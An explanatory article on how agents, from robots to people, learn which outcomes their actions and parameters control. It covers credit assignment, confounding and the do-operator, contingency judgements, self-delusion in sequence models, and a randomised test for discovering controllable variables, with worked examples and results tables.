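# How agents learn which of their own actions and parameters control outcomes

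## What it means for an action to control an outcome

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and can change how it acts based on what follows. Examples include a warehouse robot, a program that sets prices, a laboratory rat, and a person trying a new headache pill. Each must learn which of the things it observes depend on its actions. Some would have happened anyway, and others only tend to occur at the same times as its actions. An agent that cannot distinguish these from the effects of its actions will repeat useless actions and drop useful ones.

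Three fields study this problem, largely separately. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the part of AI that studies learning by trial and error, work on the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky raised in 1961. When a success follows many decisions, the learner has to divide the credit among them. Causal inference, which draws on statistics, economics and computer science, provides the mathematics for working out what would happen if someone acted differently. Psychologists run experiments on how people and animals judge whether they caused an event.

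An outcome can also depend on the agent's parameters, which here means its learned weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network), its adjustable settings (such as how large a step it takes when it learns), and the properties of its body (such as the length of an arm or the lag of a motor). A parameter matters if giving it a different value would change the outcome, so the same concepts apply to parameters as to actions.

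### Agent, environment, policy and return

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard description of an acting agent in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step t, the agent receives some representation of the state of its environment, S_t, and uses it to select an action, A_t. One step later, it receives a reward, R_{t+1}, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state, S_{t+1}. The reward and the new state depend only partly on the action, which makes it hard for the agent to learn which outcomes its actions control.

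A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Formally it is a function π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point on:

G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

where T is the last step. Many tasks have no last step, and there the usual practice is to give later rewards less weight (discounting). The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return.

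One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Suppose the robot finds one can on each of its first two searches, has a low battery after the second, and runs flat on the third. The return is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. The robot cannot tell from the return alone that the first two searches were sensible and the third was the mistake.

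Sutton and Barto treat anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors, linkages and sensors, and an animal's muscles and skeleton. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, though the agent may know a good deal about what lies beyond it. Under this rule, an agent controls the voltage it sends to its arm by definition, but it has to learn whether the arm then moves and what properties its body has.

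Most of the textbook also assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Real agents usually observe only part of the state, and the rest may influence both what they do and what happens to them.

### Seeing an action and setting it

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the damage with a clinic that offers two treatments for a chronic disease. Patients' ages are uniformly distributed on a scale from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 and above, and treatment 1 to everyone else. Treatment 0 cures any patient younger than 0.4. Treatment 1 is slightly worse and cures only those younger than 0.3 (the example doesn't specify the size of this gap, and 0.1 is a convenient choice).

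Suppose an agent watches the clinic but cannot see the patients' ages. Of 1,000 patients, about 800 receive treatment 1, and 300 of them recover. The other 200 or so receive treatment 0, and none recover. The recovery rates are 0.375 and 0. Treatment 1 looks far better, and observing a million more patients would only make these estimates more precise.

If the agent instead assigns the treatments itself by tossing a coin, the two groups have the same mix of ages. Treatment 1 then cures 30% of its patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, which reverses the ranking in the records. An agent that trusted the records and gave everybody treatment 1 would cure 30% of patients, the same share as the physicians already do, when it could cure 40% by giving everybody treatment 0.

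Age is a confounder in this example because it influences both the action (which treatment a patient gets) and the outcome (whether the patient recovers). Causal inference has separate notation for the two calculations. P(outcome | action) is the probability of the outcome among the cases where the action occurred. P(outcome | do(action)) is its probability if someone sets the action for every case, regardless of what would normally have determined it. These probabilities are 0.375 and 0.3 for treatment 1, and 0 and 0.4 for treatment 0.

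The do-operator has an exact meaning in a structural causal model. Such a model has a function for each observed variable, which computes its value from other variables and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. In the clinic, one function sets the treatment from age, and another sets recovery from age and treatment. The operation do(treatment 1) replaces the first function with the constant "treatment 1" and leaves everything else unchanged. An intervention can also use something other than a constant, such as a coin toss in place of the physicians' rule. The coin toss also ignores age, which is why randomised tests of actions are so useful.

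### Contingency

Psychologists use a simpler measure. Msetfi, Wade and Murphy (2013), in *Context and Time in Causal Learning*, set it out as a table with four counts: the outcome with the action (a), the action without the outcome (b), the outcome without the action (c), and neither (d). The contingency is

ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|not A) = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

This difference ranges from +1, where the outcome occurs whenever the agent acts and never otherwise, to −1, where acting always prevents it. At 0, the outcome is equally likely whether or not the agent acts. In the clinic, if treatment 1 is the action and treatment 0 is not acting, the physicians' records give 300/800 − 0/200 = +0.375. The coin toss gives 150/500 − 200/500 = −0.1.

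| Case | Outcome with the action | Outcome without it | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, physicians choose | 300 of 800 | 0 of 200 | +0.375 |
| Clinic, coin chooses | 150 of 500 | 200 of 500 | −0.1 |
| Headache drug | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 0 |

The formula is the same in every row, but whether the result measures an effect depends on how the action came about. ΔP measures the action's own influence only if the other causes of the outcome are equally present with and without the action. Random assignment is meant to ensure this.

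The headache drug example comes from *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated* (Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2025). In the experiment, 260 people saw the records of 48 fictitious patients, one at a time, and rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The drug did nothing, yet the average rating was about 53. Half of the participants had learned that a coin toss decided who took the drug, and had watched the toss for each patient. Their average was about 55. Most participants attributed recoveries in the treated group to a combination of the drug and some other cause, such as the headache passing by itself.

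This is compatible with an older result that Msetfi and her co-authors describe, though the two seem at odds. People rated 25 different contingencies, and their ratings correlated with ΔP at 0.97. A constant error doesn't change a correlation, so people can be very good at ranking contingencies and still put the zero in the wrong place. An agent deciding whether it has any influence at all mainly needs to place the zero correctly.

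### Reachability, strength of effect and credit

"Control" is a loose word, and three different questions tend to hide under it.

Reachability is whether an action can affect a variable at all. A variable is controllable if, in some situation, there are two actions, a and a′, for which P(variable | do(a)) differs from P(variable | do(a′)). Otherwise, it is a distractor for this agent. This test does not measure the size or direction of the effect. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a clinic in which treatment 1 was the better one would have the same causal diagram, with the same arrow from treatment to recovery.

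The strength of an action's effect can be expressed as a number. In the clinic, changing from treatment 0 to treatment 1 lowers the chance of recovery by 0.1. This figure is an average over a particular population and would differ for other patients. The strength of an effect can also depend on what the agent does next. For example, picking up a key is useful only if the agent's policy then opens the door.

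Credit concerns one past action and one outcome that has already occurred. Assigning it requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and everything else had stayed the same. The effect on an individual can differ from the average effect of −0.1, as it does for each of three patients who received treatment 1. The first, aged 0.2, recovered but would also have recovered on treatment 0, so the choice of treatment deserves no credit. The second, aged 0.35, stayed ill but would have recovered on treatment 0, so the choice is entirely to blame. The third, aged 0.6, would have stayed ill on either treatment.

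Researchers in reinforcement learning often use "credit" more broadly than this. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem as estimating the influence of an action on an outcome from experience. The measures it covers include plain averages, such as the expected return after taking an action in a state. In the narrower usage, those averages are strengths. An example from the survey shows why the distinction matters. An agent makes a series of moves, and the first one alone determines whether it reaches the reward. Every later move on a successful run is optimal, in the sense that no alternative would have done better, even though none of them helped the agent reach the reward.

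The three questions also call for different evidence. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, sorted causal questions into a hierarchy of three levels, commonly labelled, from lowest to highest, seeing, doing and imagining. Reachability and strength are questions about doing, such as whether braking hard will avoid an accident. Credit is a question about imagining, such as whether braking hard was what prevented the accident. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), questions about doing (interventional questions) typically look forward, those about imagining (counterfactual questions) typically look back, and answering a question at any level takes information from that level or a higher one.

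Even a perfect experiment can therefore establish how strong an effect is without establishing whether an action deserves credit for a particular outcome. This is because, as *Causal programming* (2018) explains, nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Suppose that in a second clinic treatment 1 still cures patients younger than 0.3, but treatment 0 cures those between 0.3 and 0.7. The physicians' records are the same as in the first clinic, and so are the coin-toss trial's cure rates of 30% and 40%. Yet in the first clinic every patient whom treatment 1 cured would also have recovered on treatment 0, while in the second none of them would have. No amount of trial data can distinguish the two clinics if the patients' ages go unrecorded.

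### Why the answers are hard to get

Delay, other causes and unobserved variables interfere with all three questions, though in different ways.

Because effects can be delayed, an agent judging reachability must choose a horizon, the number of steps after an action within which it looks for an effect. An agent that looks ten steps ahead will mistake a variable that responds after eleven for a distractor, and no finite horizon rules out a later effect. Events with other causes can also coincide with the agent's actions. In the experiments of *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, people frequently reported control over events that they had not influenced. Their judgements followed chance correlations between what they did and what they saw, and simulations showed that sensitivity to such correlations was enough to produce the illusion without any further bias. An unobserved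 variable can also hide a real effect. Suppose a button turns a lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. If the lamp is on half the time, it is lit after half of all presses and equally often when nobody presses, so ΔP is 0. The button controls the lamp completely, but an agent can discover this only by keeping track of the lamp's previous state.

Delay reduces the strength of control because a later outcome varies more for reasons unrelated to the action. The agent then needs more trials to detect the action's effect. People judge delayed effects poorly even when the contingency is strong. Msetfi and her co-authors cite an experiment that held ΔP at 0.75 and varied the delay between action and outcome. A two-second delay lowered people's causal ratings, and a delay of more than four seconds removed their impression of causing anything. Other causes also limit how high ΔP can be. If 75%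 of patients recover without treatment, a drug that cured everyone who took it would have a ΔP of only 0.25.

Confounding by unobserved variables is the most serious obstacle to measuring strength, because it does not shrink as data accumulate. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts a 2022 proof by Elias Bareinboim and co-authors that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data leave interventional and counterfactual quantities undetermined. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the missing information in models of n binary variables. If no variables share hidden causes, the causal diagram and the data together determine the effects of interventions, provided every relevant combination of values sometimes occurs in the data. If some variables do share hidden causes, an amount of information proportional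 to n stays missing even when the diagram of the observed variables is known.

Assigning credit to actions raises these problems and others. When an outcome is long delayed, the agent makes many irrelevant decisions before it occurs, and many learning methods favour the most recent action. There may also be several routes to the same result, in which case no single action was necessary. For example, if a robot sends an order twice and either copy would have been enough, the goods still arrive when either one is removed. A simple counterfactual test therefore gives neither message any credit, even though the delivery would not have happened if the robot had sent neither. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl formally define an actual cause relative to a model and a context, so two observers who model the same events differently can disagree about the cause without either making an error in logic.

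Credit is even harder to divide among parameters than among actions, because an action happens at one moment, while a weight in a neural network may have contributed to every action the agent took. Pignatelli and colleagues treat credit to individual weights as a separate problem, structural credit assignment, and leave it out of their survey.

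## When an agent's own records show cause and effect

The clinic's records misled the agent because the physicians chose treatments by age and the agent could not see the ages. Anyone estimating an effect from a dataset should therefore first find out who or what chose the actions in it, and what that person or program knew at the time.

### Records of the agent's own choices

An agent that learns online acts in its environment and learns from what follows. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that for such an agent ordinary conditional probabilities are causal. Rewards come after actions, so a reward cannot have caused the action before it. Any correlation between the two that isn't the action's effect must come from something that influenced both. But the agent computes its actions from its observations, perhaps with random numbers added, so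 it has seen whatever influenced them. It can therefore compare the rewards that follow different actions when those observations are the same.

Formally, if the observations x include every direct cause of the action a, then

P(outcome | x, a) = P(outcome | x, do(a))

The intervention do(a) changes only how the action comes about, which makes no difference to the outcome once the action's causes have fixed values.

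The equation holds only if x appears on both sides. Suppose an agent at the clinic could see the patients' ages and followed the physicians' rule. If it later compared the treatments without separating patients by age, it would get 0.375 and 0 again, this time from its own experience. Separating them by age would remove the bias, but the agent would have no data on treatment 0 for the patients whom that treatment would cure, because the rule never assigns it to anyone younger than 0.8. An online agent therefore has to explore, most simply by choosing treatments at random, as with the coin toss.

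In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), Schulte and Poupart state the main condition more precisely. The learner must be able to execute the policy that generated the data, which means it receives every observation that policy used. An agent that learns from its current policy meets this condition, and so does one that learns from a buffer of its own earlier experience, as long as it still receives the same kinds of observations.

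Records of other people's actions can also show cause and effect. The first stage of training AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, used games between human masters, and Schulte and Poupart consider this safe because the whole position is visible on the board. Their argument is convincing for a move's effect on the next position, but less so for its effect on who wins, since stronger players choose different moves and also play the rest of the game better.

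The weakest premise is that an agent knows all the causes of its own actions. This is reasonable for a policy that runs as a program, but other parts of the system can also affect what the agent does. Suppose a pricing program posts prices late when its servers are busy, which happens when many customers are shopping. Late prices will then coincide with high sales, although the policy doesn't control the delay or observe server load. People know even less about why they act. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a method for biased agents in which the agent considers the action it first intended before choosing one.

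Even when every condition holds, the guarantee covers only the effects of the agent's actions, not relations among the things it observes. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of an agent that pulls a lever to operate a door. The door's state determines both the reward and a light, and the agent can wrongly infer that the light produces the reward. Its estimate of what the lever does is still correct. The mistake would matter only if the agent found a way to switch on the light directly and expected a reward for doing so.

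An agent also cannot use its own records to answer questions asked in hindsight. An athlete can use their records to answer "What if I had taken a shot instead of passing?", but not the same question with "given that we failed to score" added, because the failure is evidence about circumstances that nobody recorded.

### Records of someone else's choices

Offline learning means learning from a fixed set of records, often made by another actor. Schulte and Poupart give a hockey example in which 800 attacks bring a player close to the goal. Half of the players are fit and half are injured, and, independently, half of the goalkeepers are fit. A player shoots only when fit, and a shot scores only if the player is fit and the goalkeeper is not.

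All 400 fit players shoot, and 200 of them score. A coach who watches the recordings without knowing who was injured sees 200 goals from 400 shots and estimates the chance of scoring at 1/2. If the coach now orders every player in that position to shoot, the 400 injured players will shoot too and miss, so there will be 200 goals from 800 shots and the chance is 1/4. The coach's estimate was too high because only fit players shot in the recordings. Players who know their own condition avoid this error, since a fit player close to the goal has a 1/2 chance of scoring whether he chooses to shoot or is ordered to.

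Driving data can have the same flaw. In another of their examples, a human driver brakes on seeing the tail light of the car ahead, but the learner has only drone footage that doesn't show tail lights. Braking then coincides with a danger that the footage doesn't show, so braking can appear to make accidents more likely. The learner can't just copy the driver either, because the driver's rule depends on a light the learner can't see. Text-only logs of language-model agents have this gap whenever the agent acted on something that isn't in the text.

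As at the clinic, more records of the same kind would not help. According to *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), the learner needs further causal assumptions or extra information. One source of extra information is a proxy, an observed quantity that depends on the hidden one, as skating speed might depend on fitness. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use proxies to recover the expected reward. Their method works only under an invertibility condition, which roughly means that the proxies must differ enough between the hidden circumstances for the learner to tell those circumstances apart.

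Another option is a learner built to tolerate confounding. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested one on twelve Atari video games, and it beat a standard learner wherever the recorded player had received different inputs from the learner. The most direct remedy is to let the agent act, which *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes as replacing the recorded policy with do(π), where π is the agent's own policy.

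### When a model mistakes its own action for evidence

A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next move of an expert. Developers can turn one into an agent by having it carry out the actions it predicts the expert would take. Records of the expert's actions may be perfectly adequate for predicting the expert, but problems arise when the model chooses the actions itself.

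Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show this with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model learns from the expert's choices and their results, but never sees the information the expert had. It then acts for itself:

1. The model predicts that the expert would open each box with probability 1/2, which is correct.
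2. It samples an action from this prediction, say box 1.
3. It adds "box 1" to its history and conditions on it. The expert only ever opened box 1 when the prize was inside, so the model now gives the prize a probability of 1 of being there.
4. It predicts a prize with certainty, as it would have done for box 2. The true probability is 1/2.

If the box holds the frog, a history has occurred to which the model had assigned probability 0, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, is undefined. This error is called self-delusion, or auto-suggestive delusion.

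The cure is to treat the model's own action as an intervention. Write θ for the location of the prize, a for the chosen box and o for what is in it. The two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the evidence an expert's choice would have provided. Opening box 1 now leaves the location as uncertain as before, and finding the frog there shifts all the probability to box 2. The agent learns only from the effects of its action, not from having taken it. Standard reinforcement learning works this way because it treats an action as a choice between outcome distributions rather than a random event to explain. Ortega and colleagues see a parallel in the brain, where the motor system sends a copy of its commands to the sensory system, which researchers suspect is why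 people cannot tickle themselves.

Correcting the delusion requires knowing the causal structure. If opening a box determined where the prize went, do(box 1) would settle the prize's location, even with the same statistics. No delusion arises if the model can see where the prize is, or if its observations are detailed enough to reveal it.

Language models can also treat their own guesses as evidence. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, the guess is part of the model's input, where it looks like a statement by a writer who knew the answer, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

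They also identify a related failure, in which the hidden factor is how well the actor will play later. In a three-round game, a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. If players choose at random, 1/8 of games are wins that start with a diamond and 1/4 are wins that start with a heart, so two-thirds of wins start with a heart. A model that imitates winners will therefore usually start with a heart, although an agent that can rely on itself to keep picking diamonds should start with a diamond. The Go records have the same weakness.

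A larger model or more of the same data would not fix either failure, because both come from the structure of the data. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusions and leads to optimal policies in the limit, and they confirm the improvement in simple games. Retraining works because the model then learns from its own records instead of someone else's.

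### Predicting well while representing the wrong thing

A learner can also go wrong when no other actor is involved, because some parts of the world are easier to predict than others. *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026) divides the world into a system, which is the part the modeller cares about, and an environment, which is everything else. A network compresses its observations into an internal representation and learns to predict what comes next. When the environment changes more slowly or less noisily than the system, the network can lower its prediction error by representing the environment.

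In one experiment, Liu trained small recurrent networks to predict an oscillator pushed by a hidden, randomly drifting force. Networks that had to predict both the oscillator and the force formed representations dominated by the environment in 55% of tasks (95% confidence interval 41–68%), compared with 24% for networks that had to predict only the oscillator. Some dominance remained in the second group because the force drives the oscillator, so tracking the force helps to predict the oscillator too. When Liu then changed how the force behaved, the first group's median error rose to 1.82 times its earlier level, while the second group's did not change.

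A larger experiment trained 2,695 networks on simple linear systems and measured what share of each representation's sensitivity was to the system rather than its environment. The mean share was 0.49, and only 2.5% of configurations exceeded 0.70. This is close to an even split, so the typical network mixed information about the system and the environment, though Liu presents the result as a failure to track the system. The more extreme result, with almost no sensitivity to the system, comes from a calculation in which a single number had to summarise the system and 10 to 100 environment variables.

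None of these networks took actions, so the study is evidence about passive prediction. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026; a different Liu) give conditions under which a predictor that also receives the agent's actions recovers the hidden variables, apart from their order and scale. The observations must preserve all the information about those variables, and the training objective must reward the network for keeping it. The actions must also change the dynamics in enough different ways. The proof uses 2d + 1 sufficiently different actions for d hidden variables, which is seven actions for three variables. Even for one variable it uses three, and an agent that can only press a button or leave it alone has two.

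The proof also assumes that the random disturbances are independent of the actions, and therefore that the actions are unconfounded. A confounded log would violate this assumption no matter how varied the actions were.

### What robust performance implies

An agent's behaviour can show that it has learned about causes. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that performs well under many changes to its environment. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible score. If regret is at most δ under every change in a large set, then for almost all decision problems that meet the paper's assumptions, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. The model is exact when δ is 0, and its error grows linearly with δ while δ is small. At higher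 regret, the model can omit weak causal links.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden binary variable determines which one can work. When the variable is 0, only treatment 0 can work, and it does so with probability p. When the variable is 1, only treatment 1 can work, and it does so with probability q. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α and gradually raises α. An optimal agent switches treatments when (1 − α)p = αq, so if it switches at α = 0.4, it is acting as if p/q = 2/3. The proof recovers the whole model by repeating this procedure with other interventions.

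The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The changes include interventions on every relevant environment variable, such as fixing or shifting its value, and mixtures of these. They also include hiding some of the agent's inputs.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows how the agent is scored.
- The best policy depends on the environment. Otherwise one fixed policy could do well everywhere without any causal knowledge.
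- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its score. A weather forecaster fits this description, but a robot that moves objects does not.

The last assumption excludes most agents that control anything. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, later proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment, provided they observe its full state. If an agent can achieve goals made of up to n steps, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its policy determines each transition probability P to within

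√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can act optimally without having learned such a model.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the requirements further, so that good average performance is enough and policies can include randomness. The transition probabilities recovered this way are causal only if choosing an action is equivalent to the intervention do(action), a condition that confounded records do not meet. Even when it is met, the probabilities do not determine counterfactuals.

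These theorems don't show how an agent represents its model internally, or whether an engineer would recognise that representation as a model. The Richens and Everitt proof also relies on unlimited exact queries to the agent's policy, and Levine lists a version for finite samples as an open problem. The theorems also don't explain how an agent could acquire the model. If two causal structures fit the training data equally well, no training method can produce an agent that is robust to every change for which the difference between them matters.

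### Checks on a dataset

- Find out who or what chose each action, and label the actions that the model generated itself. Treat those as interventions when updating on them.
- List everything that influenced the choice, including delays and faults outside the policy, and confirm that the learner has a record of it and conditions on it.
- Check the timestamps. The inputs should come before the action, and the action before the outcome.
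- Count how often each action occurs in each kind of situation. Where an action never occurs, as with injured players who never shoot, the data contain no direct evidence of its effect.
- If some of the actions were random, estimate the effect from those alone and compare it with the estimate from the rest. A difference larger than chance would explain, in otherwise similar situations, points to a confounder.
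- If an important cause is missing, look for a proxy or run an experiment. Do not take a lack of association as proof that there is no effect, because a good controller can hide its own influence.

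## Testing which observations respond to the agent's actions

An agent that can choose its actions at random can check which observations they affect, so it doesn't have to rely on confounded records. The coin toss at the clinic tested a single outcome this way. A robot may have a hundred sensor readings to test, most of which change for reasons unrelated to its actions. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) describes a procedure for this called Interventional Boundary Discovery.

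### Comparing two sets of trajectories

A trajectory is a run of consecutive observations and actions. With the default settings, the procedure has seven steps:

1. The agent collects 80 trajectories of 200 steps each under a baseline policy. The default baseline needs no training: its actions follow sine waves and respond weakly to the current state.
2. From the same distribution of starting states, the agent collects another 80 trajectories, drawing every action uniformly at random from the allowed range. This is the intervention, because nothing in the environment influences the draw.
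3. For each observed variable x in each trajectory, it calculates how far x moves on average over h steps: D_h = (1/K) Σ |x_{(r+1)h} − x_{rh}|, where r runs from 0 to K − 1 and K = 200/h. It does this for h = 1, 5 and 10.
4. For each variable and each h, it compares the 80 baseline values of D_h with the 80 randomised ones by a Welch t-test: t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/80 + s₂²/80), where m and s² are the mean and variance of each set. The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two policies had the same effect on the variable.
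5. It takes the smallest of the variable's three p-values and multiplies it by 3, with a maximum of 1. This is the Bonferroni correction, which makes up for having had three chances to find a difference.
6. It sorts the corrected p-values of all d variables from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/d. It keeps the first k variables. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false entries on the list below 5%.
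7. It outputs a mask, a list with a 1 for every variable it kept and a 0 for every other. The learning algorithm then receives only the variables marked 1.

The test takes 2 × 80 × 200 = 32,000 steps, about a tenth of the 300,000 steps that Liu and colleagues then used to train each agent.

Step 6 corrects for the large number of variables being tested. With 6 real variables and 50 distractors, testing each at the 0.05 level without this correction would let through two or three distractors by chance. If six variables all have p-values of at most about 0.0054, the correction keeps all six. If only one variable is kept, that variable's p-value must be at most about 0.0009.

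The lamp with the on-off button shows why the procedure measures movement over several widths. Suppose the baseline policy presses the button on every second step, while the randomised policy presses it with probability 1/2 on each step. In both sets, the lamp is lit about half the time and changes on half of all steps, so D_1 is 0.5. D_5 is also 0.5 in both. But ten steps of regular pressing always contain five presses, an odd number, so the lamp always ends in the opposite state and D_10 is 1. Random pressing gives an odd number only half the time, so D_10 stays at 0.5. The procedure would correctly mark the lamp as controllable, but only because of the widest comparison, D_10.

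### Results with up to 100 distractors

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on six simulated tasks in which an agent moves the joints of a simple body. The observations contained between 5 and 24 real variables, such as joint angles and speeds. The researchers added 6 distractors in the easy version of each task, 50 in the medium version and 100 in the hard version. Some distractors drifted or oscillated by themselves. In the medium and hard versions, others matched the scale and rhythm of real variables, or rose during each episode as rewards tend to.

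They then trained agents on the full observation, on the variables their procedure had selected, and on the real variables only. For comparison, they trained other agents on the variables with the highest mutual information with the actions, meaning those most informative about which action the agent had taken. Unlike the interventional procedure, this passive method was given the number of real variables. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

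| Task and distractors | Full observation | Interventional mask | Real variables only | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reacher_hard, medium | 12 | 929 | 925 | 12 |
| cheetah_run, medium | 113 | 479 | 472 | 38 |
| walker_walk, medium | 902 | 792 | 785 | 129 |
| walker_walk, hard | 414 | 842 | 785 | 87 |
| finger_spin, medium | 365 | 587 | 775 | 1 |
| hopper_hop, medium | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

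Liu and colleagues count 11 of their 12 settings as ones where the agent with the mask matched an agent that saw only the real variables. One of the 11 is hopper_hop, where no agent learned the task, so that match is weak evidence that the mask helps. The mask was also unnecessary for walker_walk with 50 distractors, where the agent coped without it even though distractors outnumbered the 24 real variables about two to one. The benefit is largest where distractors greatly outnumber real variables, as in reacher_hard, which has only six.

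In a separate test of confounding, a hidden, slowly varying process could influence both the baseline policy's actions and 12 extra distractors. Liu and colleagues switched each of these two links on and off and scored the selected variables by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected variables that are real) with recall (the share of real variables selected) and equals 1 for a perfect selection. Selection by mutual information scored 0.92 with both links off and 0.40 with both on, when it admitted an average of 8.5 of the 12 confounded distractors. The interventional procedure scored 0.93 and 0.95 in the same two conditions. With only the link to the actions on, mutual information scored 0.72, so disturbing the actions did some harm even without a confounder.

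### What the comparison can miss

The procedure compares two policies that both move the agent, so it detects a variable only if the two policies change that variable by different amounts. If the baseline policy had also pressed the lamp's button at random half the time, the lamp would have behaved identically in both sets, and the procedure would have marked it as a distractor. The formal guarantee excludes this case by assuming that any real effect changes D_h. A baseline of doing nothing, where that is possible and safe, makes such a coincidence much less likely.

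A variable can also respond in a way that D_h does not measure. Liu and colleagues constructed variables whose average level depended on the actions but whose movements did not. The default procedure found none of them in reacher_hard and at most 7% in two other tasks. Adding a second test that compared average levels found all of them and raised F1 in reacher_hard from 0.64 to 0.95. They recommend using both tests when nobody knows how the variables work. The default procedure did reliably find weakly influenced variables, even when the action-driven part had a weight of only 0.05 and noise had the rest.

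In the confounding experiments, 8.7% of the selected variables were false entries, above the nominal 5%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to dependence between the tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which allows for any kind of dependence, removed every false entry and lowered recall only from 0.975 to 0.954. This small loss of recall is worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise waste effort on variables it cannot affect.

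The procedure can only detect effects that arrive before the trajectory ends at step 200. Liu and colleagues suggest a shorter limit of ten steps when they call the widths 1, 5 and 10 horizons and explain that an effect which takes k steps to arrive may not show until the width reaches k. But the agent draws random actions throughout the trajectory, so an effect that arrives 50 steps late still changes the variable's movements from step 50 to step 200, and even one-step differences can reveal it. Longer delays make the effect harder to detect. At a delay of 150 steps, only the last quarter of each trajectory carries any effect, so the average falls to about a quarter of its full size.

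The number of steps between compared observations matters when changes are slow. If an action warms a tank by 0.1 degrees per step and the thermometer has an error of about 1 degree, one-step differences are nearly all error, while ten-step differences include a full degree of warming.

A positive result does not identify the delay between action and effect, because every action in the trajectory was random and any of them could have caused the effect. To estimate the delay, the agent can use the recorded actions to compare, for each lag L, the variable's value L steps after high and low settings of the action. This takes many more tests, which need their own correction for multiple comparisons.

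The procedure also requires someone to override the agent's normal actions. This is harmless in a simulator, but random full-strength commands could break a robot arm, and few shops would charge random prices across the whole allowed range. The random actions can come from any distribution that doesn't depend on the confounders, so the agent can randomise within a safe range. It will then learn only about effects that occur within that range, and smaller actions usually have smaller effects. Alternating baseline and randomised runs is also wise on real equipment. If all the baseline runs took place in the morning and all the randomised ones in the afternoon, the agent would appear to control the daylight sensor.

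### Predicting the action from what followed

An older approach uses an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the agent's action from the observations before and after it. If a variable helps the model predict the action, the action probably affected that variable.

*Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo et al., 2018) used this idea to find the player's character in Atari games. Contingency awareness, a term from psychology, means recognising which events depend on one's own behaviour. The paper's model divided the screen into a grid, predicted the action separately from each cell, and averaged the predictions using learned weights. Training shifted the weight to the cells that gave the best predictions, usually those containing the character. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the model picked out the chicken rather than the cars. An agent that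 received a bonus for taking its character to rarely visited places averaged 6,635 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 13 without the bonus.

Choi and colleagues also noted two situations that give the model little to learn from. While the character is in mid-jump, the player's input changes nothing. And if the policy nearly always chooses the same action, the model can predict that action without using the screen image.

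Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, put the problem on a formal footing. Their exogenous block model splits the hidden state into a part s that the agent can influence and an exogenous part ξ that it cannot:

P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(ξ′ | ξ)

In one example, an agent walks past a pond, where s is the agent's position and ξ includes the ducks. s and ξ never influence each other, and each observation contains enough information to recover both. But a camera image mixes them together, so the agent has to learn which features of the image belong to s.

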